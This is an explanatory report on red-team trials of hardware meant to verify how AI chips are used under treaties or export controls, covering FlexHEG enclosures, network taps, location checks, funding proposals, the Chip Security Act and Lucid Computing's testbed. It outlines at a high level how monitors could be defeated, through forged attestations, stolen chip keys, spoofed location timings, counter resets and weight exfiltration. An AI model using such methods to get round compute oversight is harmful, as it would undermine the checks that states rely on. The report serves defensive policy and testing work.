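# Red-team trials of AI chip verification hardware before a treaty relies on it

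## What the hardware must withstand

Developing the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialised AI chips running for months in large data centres. If governments agreed to limit or supervise that work, each would want to check that the others were complying. The chips are an obvious place to check because they are physical and countable, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Several research groups are therefore designing hardware that would let one state check how another uses its AI chips without seeing the models, code or customer data on them.

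Very little of this hardware is ready to install. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms for technical readiness and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least mature. Expert estimates in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* range from production at scale in two years, for tens of millions of dollars, to "total impossibility". One way to find out which estimates are right is to build prototypes and have a red team, a group that tries to defeat a system as a real opponent would, find their weaknesses before anyone relies on them.

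### The prototypes

Chips already contain some of the security features that verification would use. Secure boot stops a chip from running low-level software unless an approved party has signed it. Confidential computing hides data even from the machine's owner while an agreed program processes it. Both support attestation, a signed statement by a device about its identity, its state or the software it is running. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect such features to give the clearest view of what a chip has done but also to be the hardest to secure. The same silicon has to do the work and report on it, and chip designers trade security against speed. A flaw in the circuitry also usually lasts as long as the chip does, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

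A network tap copies or fingerprints the data passing along a cable so that someone can check it later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap for the links between a data centre and the outside world. It turns the traffic into hashes, short strings that change if the data change but do not disclose them. The inspecting party receives only the hashes. The owner stores the original data and, when challenged, must send the matching portion to a secure facility. Machines there can rerun a sample of the declared AI work to see whether the results match, a check called recomputation.

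Analog sensors measure the chips' power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions from outside. An inspector compares the readings with the work the owner declared. If the chips used far more energy than that work needs, the declaration is probably incomplete. But Ansari points out that power readings alone do not distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation, and that no published study gives a false-positive rate.

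Secure enclosures protect the chip and its monitor from interference. The best-known design is FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed housing that holds the AI chip and an auditable "guarantee processor", which all data entering or leaving the chip must pass through. If sensors in the housing detect an intrusion, the system wipes the secret keys on both processors. It can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. An enclosure that reacts like this is called tamper-responsive, while a tamper-evident one only has to retain signs of interference that an inspector can find.

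Location checks use the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip answers using a key unique to it, and the server times the round trip. Each millisecond allows for at most 150 km of distance. In practice the bound is loose. The *D-GATE* (2023) prototype measured about 18.5 milliseconds between Paris and a data centre in Madrid, 1,052 km away, a delay consistent with a machine anywhere within about 2,800 km. A cheat can exploit this slack. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that a fast private fibre link can make a chip appear to be somewhere else, and that anyone who takes over a landmark server can forge the timings directly. Even so, location checks are closer to use than most of the other designs. Developers have already run a rudimentary version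 on NVIDIA's H100 chips, and NVIDIA is building its own. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location verification on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

### Attacks from both sides

The literature borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover owns the AI chips and must show that it is following the rules, and the verifier checks the prover's claims. In a treaty between two AI powers, each state would probably be both a prover and a verifier.

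Most commercial security hardware protects an owner against outsiders. With verification hardware, the users of the chips could themselves be the attackers, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes. They have the equipment in their own building and can work on it for as long as they like. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that commercial versions of these technologies do not typically defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

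A prover attacks to hide forbidden work, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists several ways it could do so. The prover could exploit a firmware bug, or disguise a workload so that the checking software misclassifies it. With laboratory tools, it could open a device and reset the counter that records how much computing the chip has done. It could also run a hidden connection between two clusters it had declared separate, or steal the keys that authorise devices.

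It may be easier to fool the inspector. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to replace machines that had already left, and one defendant posed at the inspection as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald suggest powering up a sample of chips and having them attest to their identity, which a non-working replica cannot do. That would expose replicas despite their stickers, but the inspection would then depend on how well the chip protects its keys.

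The verifier has its own reasons to attack. A monitoring device may have access to some of the most valuable data a country owns, and Baker and colleagues warn that its makers could hide functions in it for espionage or sabotage. A hidden function could trigger a shutdown on a signal or a timer, or keep introducing small errors that slow the rival's research. Petrie and Aarne compare the small errors to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

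Cankaya and colleagues require their tap to prevent the prover from hiding significant amounts of information in the monitored traffic and the verifier from extracting the prover's secrets. An optical splitter gives the prover a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so the prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. Both parties contribute to any random numbers the device needs, because either one could hide messages in numbers it chose alone.

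The verifier's and prover's needs can conflict. A sealed box that erases itself suits the verifier, but the prover would like to take it apart and look for a transmitter. Baker and colleagues propose to address this by letting provers scan the devices and tear down a random sample. A trial in which the red team plays only a cheating prover would not test whether the hardware protects the prover from a cheating verifier.

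### How hard the opponent will try

CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and the difference matters a good deal for what a device has to survive.

A minimal adversary, such as a cooperative cloud company reporting its chip use under domestic law, has little reason to cheat and will not spend much on it. For that setting, Ansari suggests adapting the performance counters already on AI chips, even though they are the weakest option against a determined opponent. Petrie and Aarne are less trusting and treat AI developers under domestic regulation as covert adversaries.

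A covert adversary will cheat only if it expects not to get caught. Petrie and Aarne give the example of Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass emissions tests they should have failed. An overt adversary is willing to break the rules openly. For instance, a state might renounce its commitments and assign thousands of engineers to remove the monitoring hardware from its chips.

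Writers on treaties usually model the other state as covert. They reason that the verifier already knows about an open breach, so the hardware only has to deal with states that want to look compliant. The working paper *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* takes the idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A covert attacker loses the first time it is caught, while an open one can keep trying, so random checks can do much to deter covert cheating. On this model tamper-evident hardware is enough for verification, and Ansari reaches much the same conclusion.

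The model no longer fits once the hardware has to enforce limits as well as report on them. If a device is meant to block forbidden work in future, its owner may decide to break the treaty openly and disable it. Petrie and Aarne want tamper-responsive enclosures for that case. The scale of an attack depends on its purpose. Stealing sensitive data might take one compromised device, while escaping a licensing scheme could mean modifying thousands or millions of chips.

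The covert model seems reasonable for verification, but it can make the problem look easier than it is. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives two reasons for caution. First, a state can practice attacks secretly on replicas, fail a hundred times without diplomatic consequences, and use only the attack that has become reliable. Second, the cause of a mismatch in the records may be unclear. It might be cheating, a software error or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, and if the prover can plausibly blame a malfunction, detection becomes much less effective. A verifier that treats every fault as a violation would also wreck the agreement. Tests therefore have to establish whether someone can beat the equipment, how often it raises false alarms, and why.

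The opponent may also have helped to build the device, a problem that ordinary product security seldom faces. No state is likely to accept a sealed box from a rival, so Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open designs that both sides vet and perhaps develop together. Petrie and Aarne point out that a state could use joint development to steer the enclosure towards a design that is vulnerable to one particular laser attack, or to leave an electrical coupling between components that it could exploit under the right conditions. Finding such a flaw afterwards is hard. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to verify chip design and fabrication, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Their own design does not need a processor that both sides trust. A red team that starts with a sealed box and no documents would represent a much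 weaker opponent than the one the hardware must withstand.

### From a trial to a gate

Engineers can also gain confidence in a device through functional tests, design audits and formal proofs. A functional test shows that the device works under expected conditions, for example that a power meter reads accurately or a tap keeps up with the traffic. In a design audit, reviewers search the plans and source code for mistakes and back doors. They must then check that the finished hardware matches the plans, which for chips can mean stripping a random sample layer by layer and scanning it. A formal proof shows mathematically that a design meets its specification in every case the specification covers. Baker and colleagues describe such proofs as labour-intensive and hard to apply to complex systems. A proof also holds only under its assumptions. For example, one showing that firmware never releases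 a key does not cover an attacker who points a laser at the memory that stores the key.

A red team can choose which assumption to break. It can combine small faults that each looked harmless to an auditor, or attack the installation instead of the electronics. Formal approval is a poor substitute for this kind of testing. Baker and colleagues recount that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a component for guarding keys, despite its high security certification. Hardware-security academics also told them that chip companies rarely have leading outside laboratories stress-test their products.

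Red teaming has the opposite weakness to a proof. If the attackers fail, that shows only that this team did not find a way in with the time and equipment it had, and a better team might. It therefore makes sense to run the audits and proofs as well, and to have people criticize the published designs, which costs less, before paying anyone to attack a physical device.

A trial can settle whether a treaty should rely on a device only if it is a readiness gate, meaning a test that a prototype must pass, by a standard fixed in advance, before anyone may rely on it. Other trials can still be useful to engineers. The standard has to be fixed in advance because sponsors who write it after seeing the results can describe almost any outcome as encouraging. For an enclosure, with numbers chosen only for illustration, the standard might be that no team with ten units and six months extracts a signing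 key without leaving marks that inspectors then find in a blind check.

The judge must be independent of the builder, who wants a pass, and of both treaty parties. A prover could gain from a flaw that stays secret, and so could a verifier if the flaw gave it access to the prover's data. Failure must also have a consequence. At a minimum, the parties must not rely on the device until a corrected version has passed a new trial. This condition is probably the most likely to be relaxed under pressure. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, and on that schedule it would be tempting to record a failed trial as a list of things to fix later.

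For each of these devices, someone has to decide who should attack it, how much money, time and access the attackers should get, and what result would be good enough to call it ready.

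## Proposals to attack AI chip prototypes

In 2025 and 2026, a philanthropic adviser, two groups of researchers and the head of an engineering company each proposed testing AI verification hardware by attacking it before states depend on it. All four suggest who the attackers should be, but they say much less about budgets and access, and none specifies what result would count as a pass.

### Attackers and money

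The most detailed plan for paying attackers is in Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which closed in June 2025. Longview, which advises donors on threats from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, expected to award $2 million to $10 million. That money also had to pay for prototypes, enclosures, workshops and a new organisation to build FlexHEGs. Longview suggested a first grant of $2 million to $10 million for that organisation alone, which could have used up the entire budget.

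Longview was open to funding a dedicated team of attackers, a closed competition, or an open contest. The closed competition would vet teams for expertise and then give them substantial time and resources. The open contest, in effect a prize challenge, would pay anyone who defeated a stated protection under published rules. Longview's ideal applicant was an experienced team that would make its own attacks and also run several competitions over time. That combination makes sense because a hired team can spend months on one memory component, while a contest may bring in someone with a technique the sponsor has never heard of. But leading AI chips are expensive, so an open contest probably needs a sponsor who lends them out.

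Longview wanted "builder-breaker" contests, in which some teams build a protection and others try to get past it, for bandwidth limiters. These devices cap how fast data can leave the machines that store an AI model. A large model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, take up hundreds of gigabytes. At 10 kilobytes a second, a thief would need about 19 months to copy 500 gigabytes. The result of such a contest is simple to measure by whether the attackers move data faster than the cap. Tamper-evident enclosures have no such simple measure, since the result also depends on whether an inspector notices the damage.

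Baker and colleagues suggest that companies or intelligence agencies do the red teaming, or that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) run an international competition. Intelligence agencies probably most resemble the opponent a treaty would face, but an agency that finds a flaw in a rival's monitoring equipment may prefer to keep it secret. Other countries could see the results of a NIST competition, though states may be reluctant to show their best techniques there.

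In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (August 2026), Tom Milton proposes that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, start a verification team. The team would draw on the National Cyber Security Centre's expertise in attacking and defending computer systems. AISI would first review existing pilots, and might then try to defeat their AI components by disguising training workloads and inference workloads (runs in which a finished model answers users). Later it would host joint experiments in which experts from industry and several governments attack the latest tools. Milton cites the joint US-Soviet nuclear experiment as a precedent.

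Milton has a commercial interest in this. He runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that builds AI verification technology, and one of the pilots he wants AISI to review is Amodo's own. He acknowledges this, writing that "we're talking our own book".

He also gives the only estimates of the field's size. He thinks the world has spent less than £15 million, and possibly only £5 million to £10 million, on technical research into AI verification for international agreements. He puts the workforce at about 15 full-time engineers on fewer than a dozen projects. These figures are worth checking because a small field helps his case that Britain could lead it with a £10 million project. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in FlexHEG grants for 2024 and the $2 million to $10 million that Longview expected to award. These total between $6 million and $14 million, some of it for purposes other than treaties,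 so Milton's spending estimate looks about right.

If the staffing estimate is right and only about 15 engineers work on this hardware full-time, nearly everyone who knows the designs well is helping to build them. Independent red teams would have to recruit from general hardware security, and many of the security experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said that the treaty problem differs from the ones they normally work on. They can usually trust someone, such as the chip designer or the cloud provider, but under a treaty the designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users may all be working together for the state under inspection. A new team would need time to understand this difference before it could attack well, and a short contract might end just as the team became useful.

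None of the four proposals for AI chips includes a standing facility to run the trials. ARIA, the British research agency that commissioned the FlexHEG reports, planned one for a separate programme called Scaling Trust. It sought a contractor to design, operate and maintain an "Arena" where the programme's tools would be attacked, and issued separate calls for the research and the tools themselves.

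### What the attackers would have in their hands

Researchers can try some attacks without a prototype, because many verification designs share parts that are already in commercial AI chips. Longview wanted researchers to test those parts on products such as NVIDIA's H100. It named secure boot as a particular priority, along with the memory that could hold secret keys and the systems that produce attestations. For instance, a scheme that makes a chip renew its licence to keep running needs a stored key that the owner cannot overwrite and firmware that the owner cannot replace. An attacker who defeats either protection breaks the scheme, no matter who builds the rest of it.

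For new devices, Longview required attackers to work closely with the builders. Early on, access to the design documents can save the attackers months of working out how the device operates. This arrangement is also closer to the treaty situation, in which the opponent may have helped design the device. But a builder who hears about each problem immediately can fix it quietly or persuade the attackers that it is unimportant. If a trial is used to decide whether a device is ready, the attackers would need the same documents, but someone who does not answer to the builder would need to judge their findings.

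How much of a design the attackers should see depends partly on how much of it should be public. Baker and colleagues are torn, because publishing the details lets both sides test and trust a mechanism but also helps a prover look for ways to fool it, especially if there is no time to make it fully secure. They suggest it may be best to publish some details for vetting and keep others confidential, so that a cheating prover has to worry about checks it does not know about. A red team that sees only the published part would then be testing the secrecy as well as the hardware, and its result could become worthless as soon as the confidential details leaked.

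Petrie and Aarne want designers to test enclosures under conditions close to real deployment, including maintenance, which may be the attacker's best opportunity. They cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100 chips that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, more than eight times a day. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Technicians at such a site constantly have reasons to open machines, so a state could pass off tampering as a repair, or report a few chips as lost. A trial that gives attackers a sealed box on a bench, with no broken parts to replace and no repair records to falsify, would not test either method.

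Milton suggests holding more realistic trials in the UK, which has designated AI Growth Zones for new data centres and owns the Isambard supercomputer. He proposes using both for verification experiments and for red teaming by national security staff.

### Recommendations without a pass mark

The table compares the four proposals.

| Proposal | Who attacks | Who pays | Access | Pass standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
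| Longview | Hired teams, vetted contestants or the public | Donors, from a call that also funds building | Close work with the builders | None |
| Petrie and Aarne | An outside red team, "ideally" | A $10M–$100M development effort | Near-real conditions, including maintenance | None |
| Baker and colleagues | Companies, intelligence agencies or NIST contestants | Not settled; for research in general, philanthropists or government bodies | Perhaps part of the design kept secret | None |
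| Milton | AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, later with industry and other governments | Mainly the UK government | Existing pilots and UK computing sites | None |

The FlexHEG roadmap, by Petrie and Aarne, divides the work into four projects and recommends red-team testing without qualification in only one. One project develops a tamper-evident enclosure, and the evidence for its security should "ideally" include red-team testing. The next develops the guarantee processor, which should undergo red teaming "if possible". The third builds a log of every calculation the chips perform. Its plan includes good questions about how an attacker might falsify the log, but the only trial at the end uses typical workloads. The last project develops software to check the logs against the rules, and here the roadmap says that red-team testing should take place. The roadmap lists red teaming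 of the complete system as follow-up work, alongside user-experience testing.

Their time estimates add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years. They give no separate estimate of time or money for the red teaming, so it would be easy to cut if the engineering ran late.

Baker and colleagues come closest to making success in a red-team trial a condition of manufacture. They propose starting with development and pilot programmes, then carrying out world-class red teaming, and leaving manufacture and adoption until last. They chose this order for efficiency, because the organisations needed for the later steps have limited time. They do not say that a failure in red teaming should prevent manufacture, so a government could follow their order and still manufacture a device that it knew a red team had beaten.

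Longview's aim was slightly different, because it wanted evidence that would persuade people. Its testers had to find vulnerabilities or "credibly demonstrate" their absence to observers, including non-technical ones. A treaty does need ministers and legislators to believe the result, but a test can convince them without being hard to pass. For example, a layman finds a vault that survives ten amateurs on camera more persuasive than a technical report about one expert who needed five months to break in.

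All four proposals have a fair defence. When Longview, Baker and colleagues, and Petrie and Aarne were writing in 2025, hardly anyone had a complete device to attack, and nobody knew what it would cost to defeat one. A pass mark chosen then would have been a guess. Pilots and informal attacks are a sensible way to learn what standard is reasonable. But the sponsors could have settled some terms without numbers, such as who decides whether a device has failed and whether a repaired version must face a new team.

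### The cost of waiting

The main objection to a gate is that it could delay useful hardware until it is too late to install. Petrie and Aarne chose their 2027 target because companies plan to build enormous data centres between 2025 and 2030, and AI development after 2030 may still run on the same equipment. They cite an estimate that the total computing power of installed NVIDIA chips grows by a factor of about 2.3 each year. At that rate, if a feature that can only go into new chips arrives a year late, another 57% of the computing power installed by then will lack it.

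Delay does much less harm for parts that technicians can add to existing machines. Petrie and Aarne think that FlexHEG could reach data centres within two to four years, through new firmware or retrofitted components, if integration proves straightforward. They estimate that building it into the chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, made up of one to four years for manufacturers to change their designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier.

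Built-in circuitry suffers most from delay, but it is also where mistakes do the most harm, because manufacturers can't correct it after deployment as they can firmware. Longview was particularly interested in finding flaws in circuitry for this reason. Requiring circuitry to pass a red-team trial would take a lot of time, but skipping the trial could leave a treaty relying on millions of chips with the same permanent vulnerability.

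Even firmware may be hard to fix under a treaty. Petrie and Aarne propose requiring signatures from a set number of the parties for each update, so that no single state can impose new restrictions. If a treaty has two parties and both must sign, a state that is exploiting a flaw can refuse to approve the repair. Petrie and Aarne also consider a permanent minimum set of rules that nobody could revoke, and acknowledge that any vulnerability in it could not be patched without the users' cooperation. Red teams should attack the code for those rules before anyone installs it.

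The objection is much weaker for most other components, because a readiness gate restricts reliance on the hardware but not its installation. States could install retrofitted devices, collect readings and compare them with declarations while a red team was still testing the hardware. Meanwhile, they would need other ways to check compliance, and Baker and colleagues think some could be available quickly. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology, although their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The practical danger is that officials start treating the installed devices as proof of compliance before the trial ends. An agreement could limit this danger by listing in advance which inspections will continue until the hardware passes.

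An untested device may be better than none while a covert adversary cannot be sure that its attack will work, but a state can remove that doubt by practising on replicas. If the verifier has meanwhile cut back on inspections because it trusts the device, the device has made cheating easier.

The 2027 target was also at risk for reasons unrelated to testing. If all 15 engineers in Milton's estimate worked only on the FlexHEG roadmap, its 50 to 90 person-years of work would take roughly three and a half to six years. Petrie and Aarne published the roadmap in April 2025, and in August 2026 Milton could find fewer than three verification projects anywhere with more than five full-time staff. A red-team trial of six months or a year would add modestly to that schedule, and much of it could happen while the hardware is being built. Attackers can start testing commercial chips now, and the enclosure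 as soon as one exists.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require verification mechanisms on exported AI chips without making those mechanisms pass any test first. The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggling, not to enforce arms control, but it could put such mechanisms on far more chips than any research project.

The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure had a good chance of becoming law, but negotiators had not yet released the final text.

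*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department must require covered exports to have a "chip security mechanism" that "enables reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The department must do this as far as practicable, using techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published an amendment to the defence bill that keeps the one-year deadline and the phrase about reliable verification.

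That central requirement does not oblige anyone to attack a mechanism before Commerce accepts it. The department could cite the word "reliable" to demand a red-team trial, but the reference to techniques that are already feasible favours whatever companies can ship in time. Money may also be tight. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that Congress would need to approve $12 million in spending from 2026 to 2031 for everything the bill asks the government to do.

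The bill deals with tampering mostly after it happens. Companies would have to report when a mechanism fails to confirm a chip's location, including when there is evidence that someone has tried to disable or spoof it. Commerce would have two years to assess "enhanced" mechanisms, and up to two more years to require them if it chose to. If Congress passes the bill in December 2026, basic mechanisms would be due by the end of 2027, and enhanced ones might not follow until the end of 2030.

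Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that these deadlines are too slow. The original bill of May 2025 allowed 180 days for the first one. She also objects that a company could satisfy the requirement with "periodic" on-site audits, if Commerce chose that option, and that the text does not require the audits to be random or unannounced. An owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment out beforehand. A red team with permission to deceive the auditors would probably reveal this weakness, which no laboratory attack on a chip would do.

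Public debate over the bill has mostly been about whether companies can build the mechanisms. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later said that representatives of NVIDIA, a member of the association, had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account, which NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm. On 30 November, Faisal reports, the company announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to adopt its own tracking software. This partly answers the objection that tracking may be infeasible, but not the objection that the requirements are untested.

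Location checks are especially worth testing. Longview reviewed an early prototype in 2025 and noted that the design trusted the server's main processor, which the chip's owner controls. Longview also wanted someone to assess whether an attacker could extract the secret key that identifies the chip, and how accurate the location estimates would be if an attacker delayed the signals.

Key extraction looks like the more serious of those two attacks. A delay can only widen the area where the chip might be, although it could mislead software that calculates a single position from several response times. With a stolen key, a smuggler could leave a small computer in an approved country to answer every challenge while the chip ran somewhere else. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that fast private fibre links and compromised landmark servers could produce a false location. A trial that only measured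 how accurately the system locates chips when no one is attacking it would not test for any of these.

Skipping the trial may be a defensible risk for export control. If smugglers defeat the first mechanism, the United States loses some chips to China, but if it notices the failure, it can learn from it and demand a better mechanism. A treaty leaves less room for error, because each side relies on the devices' reports when it holds back its own AI development.

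Export enforcement and treaty verification may not stay separate, however. The bill allows but does not require Commerce to keep records of where every exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants Commerce to keep them, partly because they could help verify a treaty later. In a few years, location checks could already be running on millions of chips, and negotiators could take those years of use as evidence that the checks work. But the checks would have been tested against smugglers, who have fewer resources than a state, and the records would not show which deceptions had succeeded.

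## The first announced trial on a working AI cluster

Lucid Computing, a start-up that sells tools for checking where AI chips are and what they run, has announced the first red-team trial of verification equipment on a working AI cluster. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project inside a government-funded research institute. Lucid is adding monitoring equipment to two servers with eight NVIDIA H100 chips each, and the servers will run real workloads throughout the project. The institute will direct a red team that tries to defeat the equipment, and Lucid promises to publish the results.

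Live workloads make attacks harder for the equipment to detect. Anything unusual on a test bench is probably the attack, but on a working cluster jobs crash, users change their plans and technicians restart machines. An attacker can use these routine disruptions as cover.

### Three claims and the evidence for them

Lucid starts with a claim an owner might have to prove, such as "this cluster ran only inference during the reporting period", then chooses instruments to check it. The initial setup covers claims about where the chips are, how the owner is using them, and which model is loaded on them.

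To verify location, Lucid adds a management board to the server. The board starts up before the other components, checks their firmware and gives the server an identity that is hard to copy. Auditors can then check that the server with that identity is where it should be.

The operator signs a job manifest, a list of the work the machines are supposed to be doing. The management board signs readings of the server's power draw, and software uses these readings to estimate how much computing took place. A programmable network card and a traffic shaper limit and record the amount of data going in and out. They also send inference requests to machines at random, presumably to stop the operator from secretly reserving one for other work.

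Lucid verifies the model using the confidential-computing features already in the processors and AI chips. These features attest to the software the hardware is running and the model it has loaded.

A computer inside the cluster, which Lucid calls the Assurance Node, compares all of this with the manifest and issues a signed receipt. Each receipt is cryptographically linked to the one before, so nobody can remove or rewrite one without breaking the chain.

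Suppose the operator declares that all 16 chips served users overnight, but eight of them were training a secret model. To get a clean receipt, the operator would have to forge the attestation from those eight chips and keep their power draw and network traffic in line with the declared work. A mistake in any of these could reveal the secret training. Lucid describes this as defence in depth and says the system does not depend on a single root of trust.

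That is only true if the instruments fail independently. In that case, if the power readings and the network records would each miss a particular deception 10% of the time, both would miss it 1% of the time. In Lucid's design, the board that establishes the server's identity also signs the power readings, so an attacker who controlled the board might be able to falsify both. The Assurance Node is an even more attractive target because all the evidence passes through it. Linking the receipts protects the old ones but does not stop a compromised node from issuing new false ones.

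Lucid also chose not to copy or keep the network traffic itself. This protects users' data and probably made it easier to find a host, but nobody can later check what the machines sent. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes captured traffic, or fingerprints of it, as a "ground truth" for such checks. Lucid's network records can show that too much data left the cluster, but not whether a normal amount contained something forbidden.

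The evidence about the model would be the hardest to use between rival states. It depends on secret keys inside chips from American companies, and China would have reason to worry that the manufacturer might help the US government forge an attestation. A European red team can test whether an outsider can forge one, but it cannot test whether NVIDIA would cooperate with the US government. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that about 40 people at a verification workshop in Berkeley mostly agreed on a first system to build, which would not require trusting either side's chips. Lucid's testbed can be reconfigured, so Lucid could try that approach later.

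### Who builds and who attacks

Lucid builds the system and repairs it. The institute has technical authority over the attacks and writes the test plan, which Lucid does not review in advance. Before testing begins, the two agree on publication rules that require them to publish the results even if the system fails.

Lucid does not see the plan, so it cannot strengthen only the parts it knows the red team will attack. It does know the general categories of attack, all of which a builder should defend against anyway: interference with firmware, forged attestations and power readings, hidden or excessive network traffic, leaks through side channels, and physical tampering.

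The institute also runs the cluster, which makes the trial more realistic. A red team working for the host can get close to the position of a cheating prover, which an outside contractor could not. But the institute may not let anyone drill into a server that its users depend on. At $30,000 a chip, the price Baker and colleagues used, the 16 chips are worth about $480,000. Lucid does not mention any spare machines for destructive attacks.

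Lucid has a commercial interest in the result. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) reports that Lucid, a 15-person company, closed a $13 million funding round on 4 November and will spend part of the money on a dedicated verification cluster. Lucid sells computing capacity together with proof of how that capacity was used, so a public failure could drive away customers. This is a good reason to settle the publication rules early.

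But those rules are not yet public. Lucid plans to release them at the end of the project, along with the red team's methods. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether the rules allow long delays or redactions, for instance if the red team finds a flaw in the H100 that NVIDIA can't fix.

Lucid has not named the institute or disclosed the red team's size, budget or working time. It is also unclear who pays the red team. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls the team "government-funded", but Lucid uses that phrase for the institute and says only that someone will have paid a competent team. These details will matter most if the attacks fail, because failure by a small or hurried team would be weak evidence that the system is secure.

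Lucid appears to have published no results as of early December 2026. In an article written after 28 July 2026, Amodo described the testbed as already operating. If the project's 18 months began around then, it will end in early 2028. The first location mechanisms under the Chip Security Act could be due by the end of 2027, so the Commerce Department might have to choose them before seeing full results from the one public trial that tests a location claim under attack.

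In the meantime, Lucid is asking AI companies, governments and security researchers to criticise the claims it has chosen. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* likewise invites "red-teaming on the drawing board" to improve its design before anyone attacks it in a laboratory.

### The acceptance targets

Lucid has published four targets for the trial, more than any earlier proposal offered. One measures accuracy, and one measures how well Lucid cleans up afterwards. The other two could measure resistance to attack, depending on how the institute runs the tests.

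The accuracy target is an error of at most 10% when estimating computation from power draw, compared with H100 benchmarks. Over 30 days, 16 chips provide 11,520 chip-hours, so an estimate that was 10% too low would miss only 1,152 of them. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, the same error could hide the work of 10,000. Random errors would tend to cancel out over time, but an owner could learn to exploit errors that were consistently in one direction.

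Meeting this target would show that the estimate is accurate when nobody is trying to distort it. A cheating owner would not run the benchmarks, and might use low-precision arithmetic, which gets more calculations out of each unit of energy, or interfere with the sensor. The red team plans to try falsifying the power readings, but Lucid has not set a target for how much falsification the system must catch.

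The system must also detect any unauthorised move of the chips. This tests resistance to attack only if the red team tries to conceal the move, since unplugging a server and carrying it next door tests little more than basic function. The target refers to the chips, but the management board identifies the server, so a thorough test would include taking the chips and leaving the board behind, to see whether the chips' own attestations reveal the swap. Lucid does not specify how quickly the system must detect a move or how many it may miss. The company is also still researching how to verify location. Its chief executive, Kristian Rönn, is a mentor in the MATS research mentoring programme, whose page *Lucid Computing* lists as topics for study the failure modes of the company's location proofs and which guarantees hold under real network conditions.

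The same distinction between accuracy and resistance applies to detecting network traffic above an approved threshold. A counter is accurate if it correctly reports heavy traffic on a monitored cable, but it is resistant only if the red team cannot get data out by another route or make the traffic look smaller than it is. Lucid has not published the threshold, and an attacker can avoid detection by staying under it. If the threshold were 10 megabytes a second, for example, an attacker could send out a 500-gigabyte model in about 14 hours.

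Finally, Lucid must repair every vulnerability rated High or Critical that the red team finds in the test cycle. This is a sensible requirement for a builder but a poor measure of security. Lucid would meet the target if the red team broke the system in five serious ways and Lucid fixed all five, but also if an incompetent red team found nothing. The target does not require a second attack on the repaired system, which is the only way to find out whether it would resist one.

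The ratings may not suit a treaty. They normally come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which scores flaws from 0 to 10 and counts 7.0 and above as High or Critical. A flaw scores lower if the attacker needs physical access. Under version 3.1, a simple attack that requires touching the machine but gives complete control of it can score 6.8, which is Medium. That is reasonable for a company worried about hackers on the internet. Under a treaty, however, the prover has the machine in its own building, so Lucid could meet its target while leaving some of the flaws most useful to the prover unfixed.

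Lucid may also be unable to fix some flaws. It plans to deliver patched firmware and software, but it cannot change the circuitry of an H100.

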